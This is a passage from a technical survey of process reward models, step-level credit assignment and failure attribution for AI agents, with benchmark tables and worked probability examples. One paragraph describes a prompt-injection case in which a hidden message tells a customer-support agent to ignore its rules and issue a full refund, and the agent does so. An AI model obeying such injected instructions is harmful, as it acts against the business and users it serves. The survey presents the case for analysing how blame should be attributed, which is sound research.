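Mathematics ought to be an easier case, because whether a line follows from the ones before it is a matter of logic. In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels on steps from 75,000 solutions. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*). To make the labels more informative, the researchers favored solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current reward model. On recent science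 and mathematics exams, the finished reward model picked a correct answer out of 100 samples for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

The standard test of step scoring in mathematics came a year later. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school (the GSM8K set) to olympiad level (Omni-MATH). The judge has to name the first wrong step or state that there is none. Later steps do not count, because a line of algebra can follow correctly from a wrong number and people disagree about whether to call it correct. The score is

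$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

where a_e is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and a_c is the share of flawless solutions that it accepts. A judge that accepts everything has an a_e of 0 and so scores 0, whereas the same habit would earn 63% for step accuracy on *AgentProcessBench*.

Even experts with doctoral-level training and the reference answers found these steps hard to label. Zheng and colleagues added annotators until three agreed, up to a limit of five, and discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. The benchmark therefore lacks many of the most disputable cases, and judges may do worse on unfiltered solutions.

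A reward based on the final answer would give full credit to a solution that reaches the correct answer despite a wrong step. According to the labels, 3.5% of solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step on GSM8K, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

The table combines the original scores with more recent ones from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026). The average covers all four problem sets.

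| Judge | Kind | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Process reward model | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompted | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Prompted | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | Process reward model | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
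| o1-mini | Prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before it answers, still leads this comparison, which does not include the strongest models of late 2026. Reasoning helps because the judge can rework a calculation before it chooses a label. It can also go wrong, as *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found with smaller open models. Changing a few words of the instructions moved F1 by as much as 3 to 4 points. Some judges solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens without giving a verdict.

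Some of the remaining disagreement may be about what counts as an error. ProcessBench treats a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains its scorer to flag the first step that the solution does not justify, even if the step is true. During training, the number of flags placed before the official error rose from 158 to 379. This difference in convention would explain the rise, but nobody has checked the early flags to confirm it.

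### Computer use

A desktop agent's record can run to hundreds of screenshots, and there are usually several good ways to do the task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) divides 305 tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, with later subgoals depending on earlier ones. Annotators took 5 to 20 hours per task and produced 67,264 labels. For each step, they recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

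The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for yes answers and the F1 for no answers. Each F1 combines precision and recall. Random answers would score 50 or less. Each question counts only if the judge got the previous one right.

| | Subgoal targeted | Feasible | Progress | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent human reviewer | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 |
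| GPT-5.6 Luna (smaller) | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 |

Recognizing completed subgoals was again the easier task. Both models were much worse at judging whether a step had brought the agent closer to one, which a reward for individual steps would require. Luna's score for progress was close to chance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the question is partly subjective, since an edit can add both a feature and a bug to a program. But two people working independently agreed on progress with a kappa of 0.869, so subjectivity can explain only a small part of the gap.

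More reasoning raised Sol's progress score from 65.2 at low effort to 74.7 at maximum effort, but its feasibility score was highest with no reasoning. Judging all the tasks once cost about $250 with Sol and $15 with Luna, or roughly 82 and 5 cents per trajectory. A developer could therefore use Luna to reward completed subgoals, but not the steps in between.

Models also lean toward approval on other desktop benchmarks. *CUARewardBench* (2025) has 182 good and 164 bad actions. It includes bad actions from successful attempts and good ones from failed attempts, so that a judge cannot simply label each step by the attempt's outcome. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) reports that GUI-Owl, a family of models built for operating screens, reached only 58% to 63% accuracy on this benchmark. In one set-up, the 32-billion-parameter version recognized 89.0% of the good actions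 but only 26.8% of the bad ones.

When errors are rare, accuracy can completely hide a judge's lean toward approving steps. In the benchmark that accompanies *SeekJudge* (2026), only about 500 of roughly 5,000 steps are errors, so a judge that approved every step would be about 90% accurate. The benchmark therefore scores judges by how well they find the errors.

### Where the training labels come from

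Developers who train a process reward model instead of prompting a large language model to act as a judge need labeled steps, and each source of labels introduces its own errors.

Human labels are the most direct source, but people are slow and their conventions vary. Even a small number of labels can be effective, though. Khalifa and colleagues had a reasoning model check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 of its written checks in which every verdict matched the human label. These checks contained about 8,000 step labels. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on them scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than one trained the usual way on 712,000 labels.

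The most common automatic method samples continuations. A language model finishes the solution K times from a given step, and the label comes from how often it succeeds:

$$\hat{q}_t = \frac{\text{continuations from step } t \text{ that reach the right answer}}{K}$$

The resulting label measures a step's value rather than its correctness, and it depends on the model that writes the continuations. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations and got the best results by labeling a step wrong only if all eight failed. Under this rule, a wrong step that the model can recover from 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, chance of being labeled correct. If a correct step leaves a problem that the model solves only 20% of the time, that step has a 17% chance of being labeled wrong.

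Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared sources of labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. They used the same solutions for the first two rows. The human labels come from PRM800K.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Flawless solutions accepted, Omni-MATH | ProcessBench F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
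| A judge, Qwen2.5-72B | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

In the last column, the scorer picks one of eight solutions and only the final answer counts. The ranking reverses on this test, though the differences are small and a simple majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the many solutions that reach a correct answer through a wrong step. A scorer that detects the wrong step may reject such a solution, and the rejection counts against it on this test. Developers who tune a scorer on this test alone can end up with one that mostly judges the final answer instead of the steps. In four published process reward models, the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

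Confusing a value with correctness also causes trouble when someone combines the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. For the policy that acts usefully nine times in ten, the values after each step of the successful attempt at the puzzle are 0.53, 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Their product is 0.11, although every step was right. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score alone worked better for scorers trained on sampled continuations.

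Sampled labels are sometimes less noisy than this. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses them for short chains of reasoning about software tests. People who reviewed 450 of the labels corrected 46, or about 10%.

A scorer trained on a lenient judge's labels becomes lenient too. The scorer in the second row of the table accepted nearly every flawless olympiad solution but located fewer than a quarter of the errors. The judge that supplied its labels had the same tendency but was more accurate, scoring 61.2 on ProcessBench with a majority vote over eight samples. Label quality can also differ by type of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a scorer for systems that search for documents before they answer. People agreed with 84% of its judge's labels. Agreement with a stronger model's checks (kappa) was 0.82 for answers and 0.52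 for searches, but only 0.12 for the reasoning in between, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added useful information.

Combining the two automatic sources removes some of the errors. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the sampled continuations and the judge gave the same location for the error. This left about 40% of the data, and a scorer trained on that subset did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels.

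A formal proof checker avoids a judge's leniency and the randomness of sampling, but each step must first be translated into the checker's language. In one of *LeanPRM*'s examples, a mathematically sound step got a negative label because the translation cited a library theorem in a form the checker did not accept.

TIPS, short for Thinking-Induced Process Supervision, needs no step labels for training. The scorer reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if not. GRPO then gives the same credit to everything the scorer wrote, including the step labels. Fan and colleagues reason that checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions, so rewarding the predictions also strengthens the checking. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's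 ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. In a test with a related model, leaving out the written reasoning reduced the gain from 13.9 points to 0.7.

Fan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much the reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

Z is the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R the model's internal representation before it starts to reason. The left side is the information that Z adds about Y. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, the second depends on the error rate P_e of the final prediction, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if all the step labels were known. Suppose the outcome is initially a coin flip (1 bit), the scorer is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels fully determine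 the outcome (0 bits). The reasoning must then contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If knowing the step labels still left half a bit of uncertainty, this minimum would fall to 0.03 bits.

Agent tasks are closer to the second case. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, even if none of the steps it took was wrong. On *AgentProcessBench*, TIPS raised accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, to 49.1% at best. The method can also fail in mathematics if the scorer finds a shortcut to the outcome. When Fan and colleagues trained the older Qwen2.5-7B this way, its final predictions improved quickly, but its step labels soon peaked and then got worse.

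## Why is it hard to tell which step caused the result?

A step contributed to a result if the result would have been different, or less likely, without it. Measuring that contribution requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but the transcript of an attempt records only what happened.

The comparison also depends on which alternative one has in mind. For an action *a* in situation *s*, Zhang defines credit as a difference between two expected rewards, which in simplified notation is

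$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a, \rho] - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim q}\big[\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a', \rho]\big]$$

The alternative action a′ comes from a reference distribution q, and ρ stands for the conditions under which the attempt continues, including which policy acts afterward. If q is the policy's own action probabilities and the same policy continues, Δ equals the advantage. With a different q or ρ, Δ is a different quantity, even for the same action in the same transcript.

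### One mistake, two policies

Suppose a room contains two keys and only one fits the door. An agent picks the right key half the time, and when it does, it succeeds 95% of the time. If it picks the wrong key, it can still go back. The table compares a policy that recovers from this mistake 90% of the time with one that recovers 10% of the time.

| | Recovers 90% of the time | Recovers 10% of the time |
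|---|---|---|
| Value before the choice | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.925 | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525 |
| Advantage of the right key | +0.025 | +0.425 |
| Advantage of the wrong key | −0.025 | −0.425 |

The same mistake harms the second policy 17 times as much. A judge that reads only the step sees the same text in both cases, so it gives the same score, which can be right for at most one of them. Reading the rest of the transcript helps only a little, because it shows whether the agent recovered this time, not how often it would recover.

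The advantage also changes as the policy learns. If the second policy learned to pick the right key 99% of the time but got no better at recovering from the wrong one, the wrong key's advantage would be −0.84 and the right key's would be less than +0.01. Step scores that were accurate at the start of training would by then give the right key far too much credit.

### Finding the decisive error

Most research on this problem asks a judge to name the step that caused an attempt to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task. It contains 184 logs of failed attempts by 127 systems in which several language model agents work together on questions that require research and tools. Each log is labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive error.

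Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction, with the later steps adjusted to match, would have turned the failure into a success. Unlike the advantage, this definition assumes that everything goes well after the correction. Suppose the policy that usually recovers picks up the wrong key and then ruins its recovery with one bad step. By this definition, the decisive error is picking up the wrong key, even though that choice has an advantage of only −0.025 and the step that ruined the recovery has one of −0.90.

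Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the failing step for a later benchmark, TraceElephant, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Under this definition, the ruined recovery would be the failing step. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, the failing step is the fact-checker's.

Three experts labeled the Who&When logs by reading them, which took 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion. Zhang, Yin and colleagues then tested three ways of asking GPT-4o for the same information:

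- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

The short logs in the table come from automatically generated teams of agents and have at most 10 steps. The long logs come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and have 5 to 130 steps. In each cell, the first percentage is for a judge that received the correct answer to the question, and the second is for one that did not.

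| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3 / 51.1 | 55.2 / 53.4 | 12.5 / 13.5 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
| Step by step | 35.2 / 26.0 | 34.5 / 32.8 | 25.5 / 15.3 | 7.0 / 8.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 30.1 | 51.7 / 36.2 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 6.9 / 6.9 |
| Random choice | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

Reading everything at once found the agent most accurately, averaging 53.5% over the four settings. Going step by step found the step most accurately, but averaged only 14.2%. When not given the correct answer, all three methods found the step in short logs less often than random choice. Providing the answer raised step accuracy on short logs by 7 to 10 percentage points for the two methods that read in portions. It made little difference to step accuracy for the method that read everything at once, or for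 any method on long logs.

On long logs, the judge that read everything at once gave an answer within five steps of the label 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the step-by-step method. Some of its errors may have come from miscounting the steps. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the experts' guidelines to the prompt, and GPT-4o's step accuracy on long logs rose from 6% to 24%.

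### Disagreement about the labels

Ma and colleagues also reviewed the labels on 29 of the long logs and considered 14 of them uncertain. In 9 of these 14, the agents made several attempts, each with its own mistake. In 7, the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step. GPT-5's answer matched the labeled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%.

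Experts who work independently disagree even more. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure in each of 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

In and colleagues argue that benchmarks with a single right answer understate how well language models identify the steps that caused a failure. They asked each model three times and ranked the steps by how often it named them, then compared this ranking with one based on the experts' marks. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long logs, compared with 0.13 for random rankings, and 0.79 on short logs, compared with 0.31. The models' choices are therefore far from random. But agreement with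 experts does not show that the chosen steps caused the failure, especially when the experts disagree about most of them.

### What models represent and what they answer

A judge might fail to name the right step because it doesn't detect the error, or because it detects the error but doesn't use that information. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) examines this question. It first measures how well current models do on part of the Who&When dataset when simply asked to find the error.

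| Judge | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

On short logs, these models find the step at least twice as often as GPT-4o did with its better methods and without being given the answer. On long logs, they find it about three to five times as often. The percentages are consistent with 63 short and 28 long logs, so the two Opus models differ by one log on the long ones.

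The researchers then examined the internal states of seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a model processes a log, it computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from the hidden state at the end of each step whether that step was the labeled error. On a new log, the probe's answer is the step with the highest score.

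| Model | Best prompt, short / long logs | Probe, short / long logs | Grafting, short / long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.3% / 7.1% | 47.6% / 28.6% | 30.2% / 10.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2% / 7.1% | 46.0% / 28.6% | 34.9% / 25.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.1% / 7.1% | 44.4% / 21.4% | 22.2% / 17.9% |

The probes did better than every prompt on all seven models. On short logs, the probe for Qwen2.5 7B was nearly as accurate as the best large model. Zheng, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the faulty step that does not appear in their answers.

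Grafting tests whether a model can use this information. Some of the model's attention heads, which pass information between tokens, concentrate on the faulty step, and others strongly influence which step number the model outputs. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and adds the winning step to the second group's signal. Grafting did better than the best prompt for every model and both kinds of log, but it usually recovered only part of the probe's advantage.

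The comparison favors the probes, because they learned from labeled logs and the prompted models did not. A probe could learn patterns in the benchmark, such as the kind of step that experts tend to blame, without detecting what caused the failure. The researchers also used labeled logs to choose the heads for grafting. The study did not probe any of the large models, so their errors may have other causes. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, also studied hidden states and found only a limited separation between the faulty step and the others, so they trained an additional network to bring out the difference.

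### Length and missing information

Log length is the cause of difficulty that newer models have eased most. In 2025, all three original methods fell to nearly 0% step accuracy on logs of 93 to 130 steps. By October 2026, *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left the single-agent logs of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, out of its tests because results on them were nearly saturated. Logs from several cooperating agents remain harder.

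Incomplete records caused part of the apparent problem with length. Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it had received, so a judge often cannot tell whether an agent reasoned badly or was given bad information. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably traced from such logs. On their own benchmark of 220 failed attempts with complete records, a judge found the right step in 30% of cases when it could look up any part of the record, and in 17% when it had only the agents' outputs.

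### Errors that spread

One mistake often leads to others, so a judge has to tell the original mistake from its consequences. In an example from *DeFA*, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives a count based on that comparison. The benchmark labels step 16 as the mistake, but correcting the count at step 19 would also have fixed the final answer. *SIRCA* (2026) points out that a test that considers only the final outcome cannot reliably separate the step where an error began from the steps that passed it on. The same problem helps explain why judges on *AgentProcessBench* were worse at finding the first error than at labeling steps.

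The most visible step can be the wrong one to blame. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The harm occurs when the agent issues the refund, but that step only carries out a decision it has already made. If the policy nearly always acts on such a decision, issuing the refund has an advantage close to zero.

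A careful reader can often follow such a chain, because each agent passes its results on as text. Stronger models should therefore keep getting better at following these chains, as long as the record includes the reasoning behind each decision.

### Effects that appear later

Some mistakes look reasonable until much later. A poor plan, for example, may cause no visible trouble for twenty steps. In the Magentic-One logs collected by Chen and colleagues, the judge found the failing step 8% of the time when that step was in the first third of the log, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. The other two systems in the benchmark showed no such trend, so the trend depends on how the agents work. Magentic-One often explores and revises its plan at length, which puts many steps between an early mistake and its first visible effect.

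A judge that scores each step as it happens, however capable, cannot use evidence that appears only later. If the judge instead reads the finished attempt, it has that evidence, and a stronger model can make better use of it. But the judge then also sees how the attempt ended, which can affect how it scores every earlier step.

### Two steps that fail together

Sometimes no single step is responsible. Suppose a refund goes wrong only if the agent misreads the policy and then botches the final check. Each mistake happens 30% of the time, independently of the other, and both happened in this attempt.

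Repeating either step alone would lower the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.70, so the two effects add up to 1.40. But repeating both steps would lower the chance of failure to 0.3², or 0.09, a total effect of only 0.91. Testing the steps one at a time therefore counts part of the effect twice. If the agent already repeats one step, repeating the other as well lowers the chance of failure from 0.3 to 0.09, an effect of 0.21. Measured this way, the two effects add up to only 0.42.

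The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a step's effect over every order in which the agent could repeat the steps. Here it gives each step (0.70 + 0.21)/2, or 0.455, so the shares add up to 0.91. In Shah's test on a simulation with this structure, a program that estimates Shapley values returned 0.44 and 0.45.

Other rules divide the blame differently. The agent has a 0.91 chance of success before the first step. Misreading the policy lowers that chance to 0.70, and doing the check incorrectly lowers it to zero.

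| Rule | Misreading the policy | Botching the check |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | All the blame | None |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Advantage | −0.21 | −0.70 |

A stronger model may be more likely to notice both mistakes, but it cannot find the correct division of blame, because that depends on the rule used. Calculating the Shapley value or the advantage also requires the 30% error rates, which are not in the transcript.

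Ma and colleagues edited instructions or plans in real failed attempts and reran the agents from the point of each edit. They found that several different edits could each fix the same failure. The reruns confirmed or refuted only 30% to 60% of the suspected causes.

### What the transcript leaves out

The credit for every step depends on how well the policy recovers from mistakes, and a judge usually has no information about that. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on process reward models. Six language models finished partly written mathematics solutions many times, and the researchers compared each model's success rate with the rate predicted by a leading process reward model. The predictions were generally too high. On MATH500, a standard set of problems, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 28 percentage points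 for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 1B, and 10 points for Qwen2.5 7B.

Park and colleagues attribute the overestimates partly to the scorer not being told which model will continue the solution. They say the overestimates are larger for weaker models, but on harder competition problems, two models trained for long reasoning had the largest average gaps, 48 and 51 points. Retraining the scorer's last layer on examples of how the continuations turned out reduced the gap on these problems to less than 10 points for all six models. The retraining required new attempts because the text of the solution did not show how the continuations would turn out.

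Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score into two parts:

$$r - q^{\pi_2} = (r - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2})$$

Here r is the score, π₁ is the policy that supplied the training labels, π₂ is the policy now under evaluation, and q is each policy's true chance of success from this point. The first part is the scorer's own error, which better training can reduce. The second is the difference between the two policies' chances of success. Suppose a scorer learned perfectly from the policy that recovers from the wrong key 90% of the time. It would still give the situation after the wrong key a score of 0.90 when evaluating the policy that recovers 10% of the time, for which the correct score is 0.10. To address this, Qiao and colleagues combine several scorers and favor the lower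 scores. This generally reduces overestimates, but it does not measure how well the policy under evaluation recovers.

In the example with the two keys, a judge that ignores the policy can at least tell that picking the wrong key hurts, since that action has a negative advantage under both policies. Knowing whether an action helped or hurt may be enough to choose between two actions, but not to divide credit among the steps of an attempt. Zhang proves that a record of the text, the action and the outcome sometimes isn't enough to tell even that much.

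An example with locks illustrates the proof. Half of all doors have a brass lock and half have a steel one. The agent sees the lock, always picks the matching key and always succeeds, but the transcript records only the key and the success. Suppose brass keys open every lock and steel keys open only steel locks. Choosing brass instead of steel then makes no difference at a steel lock and turns failure into success at a brass one, so on average it raises the chance of success by 0.5. If instead steel keys open every lock and brass keys open only brass locks, choosing brass lowers the chance of success by 0.5 on average. The transcripts are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether choosing brass helps or hurts.

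More transcripts from the same agent would not help, and neither would recording the type of lock, because the agent never tries a key that doesn't match. A language model could guess the answer from what it has learned about keys elsewhere, and the guess may be good in familiar settings. Checking it requires returning the agent to the same door and having it try the other key. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for the same kind of test before blaming an agent's failure on something earlier in its record.

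## Does seeing the outcome distort the scores of earlier steps?

A judge that scores steps after an attempt is over usually knows how it ended. People who know how a decision turned out rate it differently from people who don't, and psychologists have identified two separate reasons.

### Hindsight bias, outcome bias and outcome leakage

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was beforehand. In the founding experiment, published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. Some readers learned nothing about the result. Others read that one of the four outcomes had happened, and different groups were given different outcomes. All of them then estimated how likely each outcome had been in light of the account.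 On average, readers who had been given an outcome rated it as more probable than did readers who knew nothing about the result. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the effect remained. The effect has held up well since, and *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on hindsight bias, in areas from medical malpractice to accident investigation.

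Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker could have known at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with descriptions of gambles and medical decisions, such as a doctor's choice to perform a risky heart operation. Two versions of a case had the same decision and stated risks, but the operation succeeded in one and the patient died in the other. Participants rated the doctor's thinking as better when the operation succeeded, although they had all the information the doctor had. The participants they asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

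Hindsight bias distorts estimates of how likely an outcome was, while outcome bias distorts judgments of how good a decision was. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* found both in physicians who reviewed short written cases. It suggests that real records could make hindsight bias worse, because a reviewer who knows about a bad outcome can search them for signs that seem to confirm it. A language model judging hundreds of agent steps would have even more to search.

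Outcome leakage means that information about the final result enters scores meant to measure individual steps, whatever the cause. For example, suppose an agent has to export a file with one of two tools. According to the log, one tool has worked in 90% of past runs and the other in 60%. The agent picks the first tool, and the export fails by chance.

| Effect | What the judge does in the example | How to measure it |
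|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | Puts the prior chance of failure at 40%, although the log implies 10% | Ask for the chance of failure with and without the outcome |
| Outcome bias | Accepts the 10% but rates the choice of tool as poor | State the chances, vary only the outcome, and ask for a rating of the decision |
| Outcome leakage | Gives the choice a lower step score than it would have given after a success | Score the same step with different endings, or with none |

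Either bias causes leakage if it changes a step score, but leakage can also occur without either one. For example, a judge may mark down every step of a failed attempt without estimating a probability or rating a decision. Leakage is not always harmful, because when nobody knows the chances in advance, the result can contain real evidence about a step.

### How much direct evidence exists?

A direct test would have a judge score the same agent steps with a success at the end, with a failure at the end, and with the ending removed. Whether the agent succeeded or failed would have to be determined by chance, so that the outcome contained no information about the steps. No published study appears to have done this. Some experiments change the outcome but measure something other than step scores. Others test judges of agents but don't change the outcome while keeping the steps the same.

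The simulated support desk in Mohammadi's study comes close to testing this, because some of its planted faults led to a wrong refund and others did not. Among the faults that left the reply unchanged, the step judge flagged all 125 that preserved the correct outcome and all 75 that did not. If a good outcome concealed bad steps, the judge should have missed more of the 125. But the judge had instructions to check each step against a written procedure, which left little room for the outcome to affect its scores. The test also could not reveal a small effect, because the judge caught every fault in both groups.

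### Do language models overestimate how predictable a result was?

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested current models for hindsight bias with 90 everyday situations. Each had two possible consequences, and none involved an agent. Every question went to the model in a separate call, so the model had no earlier forecast to look back on. Jhang compared four conditions:

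| Condition | Does the model learn what happened? | What it has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | No | The probability of the consequence |
| Reconstruction | Yes | The probability it would have given beforehand |
| Reconstruction with an instruction | Yes | The same, setting the outcome aside and using the situation alone |
| Confirmation | Yes | The same question as in foresight |

The last condition prevents a misreading. A model that knows a consequence occurred should say that its probability is 100%, so a high answer there is correct. Only the two reconstruction conditions can reveal hindsight bias. For each situation, Jhang averaged the shift over both consequences:

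$$b = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\left[H(O_k) - F(O_k)\right]$$

F(O_k) is the foresight probability of consequence k, and H(O_k) is the probability the model reconstructs after learning that k happened. Hindsight bias would make b positive.

When told to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the actual consequence a slightly lower probability than they had in foresight, the opposite of hindsight bias. The upper confidence bounds on this shift, b, ranged from −0.29 to −2.42 percentage points. Without the instruction, b was 3.93 points higher for Sonnet and 0.85 points higher for Flash at its higher reasoning setting. Combined with the bounds, these increases put b at no more than about 2 points for Sonnet and still below zero for Flash. Jhang had set 5 points in advance as the smallest effect worth attention.

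Jhang does not identify the cause of the negative shifts. The models may have seen the situations in training, since they come from a public dataset, and the wording of the reconstruction question may also have contributed. In people, too, the direction of the shift can depend on the question. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated results as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, but remembered their own forecasts as closer to what had happened than they were. A small or negative shift on one question therefore does not rule out hindsight bias on another.

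Earlier models had shown more hindsight bias. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models 1,000 tests for each of 30 biases, including hindsight bias. Each test describes a manager's decision in two versions, and the difference between the versions is meant to trigger the bias. All 30 biases appeared in at least some models. The scores are better at showing whether a bias is present than how large it is, because they divide the difference between two answers by the larger answer's distance from a reference value. If that value is zero, a change from 10% to 20% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%.

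Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated a human study of how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people, according to *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026). Matsuura and colleagues (2026) compared clinical timelines and found that models' judgments shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight bias. A complete timeline also includes other later events, so some of that shift could be a reasonable response to new information. Neither study tested scores for agent steps.

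### Does bad luck count against a sound decision?

Nakayashiki's own experiment, run in October 2026, isolates chance better than any of these, and it concerns an agent's decision. It covers 256 recurring tasks, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index. Each task has two tools that differ only in recorded reliability. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. A scripted agent chooses one, and the experimenter assigns a success or a temporary failure. The gap between the tools is too large for one more result to change which is better.

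The model writes a lesson from the run instead of scoring the choice, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published method for giving agents memory. A fresh session of the same model then reads the lesson, the complete log and the previous result, and names the tool it would use next. If the lesson gives advice based on bad luck, the second session should choose the worse tool more often.

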